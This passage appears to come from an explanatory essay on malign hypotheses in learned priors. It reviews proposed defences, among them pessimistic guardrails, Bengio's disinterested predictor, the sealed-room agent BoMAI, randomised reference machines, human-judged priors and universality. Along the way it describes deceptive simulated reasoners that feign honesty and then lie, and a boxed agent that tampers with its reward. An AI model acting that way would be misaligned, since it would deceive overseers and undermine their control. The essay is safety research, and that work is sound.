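The paper tests its guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 moves, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates. A large malign lead would force the designers to use a very small α, where the guardrail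 was least useful.

Unlike the imitator's rule, this method can offer some protection when two theories will always make the same predictions about the data. In the paper's example, one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records it. While the recording works, no observation changes the odds between them. A guardrail with a small enough α checks actions against both theories, so the first can be enough to block an action that would damage the recording equipment.

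The same might apply to the muman. If the system consults the hypothesis that the woman is human, it can reject plans that would harm her under that hypothesis, however much weight the muman hypothesis has. But consulting the muman hypothesis can also lead it to reject plans that Mu would consider harmful. Somebody also still has to specify what "harm" refers to under each hypothesis, which is part of the unsolved problem of inferring values. The paper leaves this specification to future work.

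### Bengio's disinterested predictor

The programme has since moved on to the predictor itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. If someone writes that a dam is safe, the dataset records as fact only that the person wrote it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by too much.

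Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal Bayesian answer. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group is dangerous and training increases the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that the starting share is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false reports that an action is safe, and few predictors would make such errors by accident.

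This addresses a different danger from the one Christiano describes. The theorem measures safety relative to the ideal Bayesian answer and assumes that a guardrail using that answer would be adequate. If malign hypotheses held 99.9999% of the weight, the ideal answer would reflect their false claim that an action was safe. A predictor that repeated the claim would make no error by this standard, and it would count as honest because the paper defines honesty as approximating the Bayesian answer.

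The paper considers the possibility that a hidden strategic actor best explains the data, and argues that lasting harm would still require a rare pattern of departures from the ideal. That helps only if the ideal is not already malign. The paper suggests a broad prior, such as one that favours short descriptions, in which mechanisms that could carry out a difficult harmful plan should have little weight. Christiano disputes this, because a few very short programs can outweigh an enormous number of harmless long ones. The paper also says that its theorems don't settle whether the Bayesian answer accounts for the relevant dangers.

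### A sealed room

A system could also be safe because it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that is sealed in a room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximizes only the rewards it receives within the episode. If it predicts that nothing outside the room can affect those rewards, it has no reason to seek power there.

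The agent acts on its single most probable model of the world, so that model has to be one in which the outside world doesn't influence rewards. In a dangerous alternative model, the reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which something outside might change later. Both models can fit everything the agent has seen. In the published version, the prior penalises models that use a lot of memory, and the proof assumes that modelling the outside world's influence on rewards takes more memory than leaving it out.

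Concerns about malign hypotheses had already influenced the design. Cohen had offered prizes for comments on a draft in the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately could have a short description. Christiano won $90 for an objection to basing the prior on description length, and Cohen changed the prior in response. Christiano won another $35 for suggesting that simulated aliens could turn simple models of the world into fast approximations, which would reduce the effect of a penalty on running time.

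The paper proves that the agent eventually becomes at least as capable as a human and has no ambitions outside the room. It gives only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before then. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) reaches almost the same conclusion with the same limitation.

Christiano thought the eventual result was easier to prove than it appeared in the draft. He argued that the best model loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's and turns out to be wrong. This can happen only finitely many times, so the agent must eventually behave as it would under the intended model. Cohen replied that the agent never tests predictions about actions it doesn't take. A model could therefore be right about everything the agent has done and wrong about what would happen if the agent tampered with its reward.

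Christiano answered that such a model is harmless until the agent acts on it, which also tests it. Cohen wanted a proof that didn't depend on the agent learning from dangerous mistakes. Christiano accepted that aim but wasn't convinced the design achieved it, because many other things could cause the same trouble as the computer's memory.

Christiano noted that the boxed agent gives answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are good. The agent doesn't learn what people value.

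### One model or many

Using only the most probable model, as BoMAI does, can be safer than averaging many. Malign hypotheses with 10% of the weight can change an average, but they have no effect on the most probable model's predictions if that model is the intended one. The intended model can rank first even when malign hypotheses hold most of the total weight, as when a thousand malign programs each have half the intended model's weight and together hold 99.8% of the total.

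Choosing the single best model removes the advantage that Wei Dai's simulators get from running a trillion reconstructions of Earth if each model is a program that reads from one fixed place, since the other reconstructions don't make any one of them more probable. But many learners use models that assign probabilities, and one such model could describe picking a place in the simulators' world at random and reporting what happens there. Any of the reconstructions could then account for the data, so this one model would have their combined weight, and choosing the single best model would not protect against it.

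Predicting with the single best model can also produce many more mistakes than averaging over models. Suppose a million malign programs each have slightly more weight than the intended model and deviate at different moments. An average over all of them and the intended model loses about 20 bits before the intended model has most of the weight. A learner that uses one model at a time could follow each malign program in turn and make a million false predictions. Cohen notes in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the limit on errors grows with log(1/w) for an average but with 1/w for the single best model, where w is the intended model's prior weight.

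Using only the most probable model helps if that model is the intended one. If a malign model is ahead by even one bit, it controls every prediction until it makes a visible mistake. The muman never makes one, so a system that learns values this way could permanently adopt Mu's values.

### Choosing the reference machine at random

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers using very precise historical data to choose the reference machine, so that simulated reasoners can't aim at learners whose machine suits their world. A designer might use the last digits of a million old temperature readings. Reasoners who couldn't work out those digits wouldn't know which machine the learner uses, and Xu hopes that no civilisation would then find the decision worth attacking.

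Xu says this hope assumes that simulating history so precisely is hard, which may not be true in every universe, and that the civilisations can't coordinate. If they can, they could agree to share the work and the gains even though none of them knows whose world the machine favours.

The first assumption is doubtful when the reasoners are also trying to match ten thousand ratings by one woman. If they can simulate her life closely enough to do that, they can probably read the thermometers too, so the randomisation would protect best against reasoners who couldn't have matched the feedback record anyway.

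Even if both assumptions hold, hiding the machine may not be enough. Choosing a machine at random could cancel the 20 to 30 bits Xu thinks the reasoners save by aiming at the right machine, but not the 296 bits they saved in the example with coordinates. A random machine could also make the intended model longer, since it might be a poor language for describing our world. Any reduction in the malign lead would help with both predictions and values, because it happens before the learner sees any data.

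### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes replacing program length with human judgment. Instead of searching for a short program, the learner searches for a text that explains the data. For the water panel, the text might say that the residents worry most about leaks and pay too little attention to future repairs. People judge how plausible the text was before anyone saw the ratings, and how probable each rating would be if the text were true. The learner looks for the text with the highest

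log(plausibility) + the sum of log(probability of each rating).

This method is Bayesian reasoning with human judgments in place of the universal prior. People use the best text to predict new cases, and a neural network is trained to copy their predictions. The network no longer has to generalise from the old ratings to unusual plans, because people can give it examples of what the text implies about such plans.

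The plan is meant to solve the problem Christiano described in *Better priors as a safety problem*, that we would not endorse a network's built-in preferences among hypotheses. It only requires people to find an honest explanation more plausible than a malign one, even if the intended model has no short program. A text claiming that the raters are alien impostors could fit every rating and still get a very low score for plausibility.

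This could help with values as well as predictions. If people judged the muman a billion times less plausible than a human with ordinary tastes, it would start 30 bits behind, and the ratings would never make up the difference.

A text with as much information as a large neural network would be far too long for anyone to read. People would need AI assistants to check it, and those assistants would already have to be trustworthy. The search would also favour any text that persuaded people to rate it too highly. A malign hypothesis would then have to fool the judges rather than be short, and nobody has shown that this is harder.

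### A learner its hypotheses can't outwit

Another possibility is to write a better prior by hand. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested one that treats physical laws and bridge rules differently. The laws would need a short program, but the bridge rules would come from a large random table that is quick to run. Long bridge rules would then carry almost no penalty, so simulators would gain little by avoiding them.

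Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a loophole. A very simple universe could run every possible program, and the free bridge rules could pick out the one that a malign hypothesis needs. Kosoy answered that random tables rarely pick out a particular program. With a table of 1,000 entries, each bit of the program's length would require about ten bits, so hiding the program in the bridge rules would use more bits than it saved.

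Christiano was still "kind of scared" of writing a prior by hand, because attackers could exploit any remaining mistake. Kosoy thought many mistakes would be harmless. If a prior wrongly favours a certain kind of universe, most attackers will have evolved in such universes and will tend to share the bias, so they won't be especially good at predicting ours.

Christiano would prefer a learner that can find any insight that attackers simulated within its hypotheses have found. Suppose these attackers gain weight by working out that some decisions matter much more than others. A learner that worked this out too would give extra weight to the possibility that it is making an important decision in the real world, and the attackers would lose their advantage. The designers wouldn't have to anticipate each insight, as long as the learner could find it when the attackers did.

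Cohen asked whether, if a malign model can beat the true model of our world, a second malign model could beat the first, and so on. Christiano replied that the first one wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which leaves the second nothing to improve on. By the same reasoning, the first malign model would have no advantage if the learner already had the better prior.

Christiano has tried to make this idea precise under the name universality. Roughly, a reasoner is universal with respect to a computation if it already takes into account any knowledge that could reasonably be attributed to that computation. If a simulated civilisation had worked out which ratings a woman would give, a universal learner would take those ratings into account without having to rely on the civilisation's report. It would also take into account when the civilisation planned to start lying.

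It is hard to define what a computation knows. A program that simulates a civilisation contains only instructions and numbers, and nothing labels the part that represents its inhabitants' beliefs. A strict definition might credit the program with knowledge that no reasoner could extract, while a loose one might miss a plan hidden in unfamiliar physics. A learner that satisfied a good definition could tell that the muman is pretending within the muman hypothesis. But the ratings fit both that hypothesis and the ordinary one, so the learner would still have to decide which is true.
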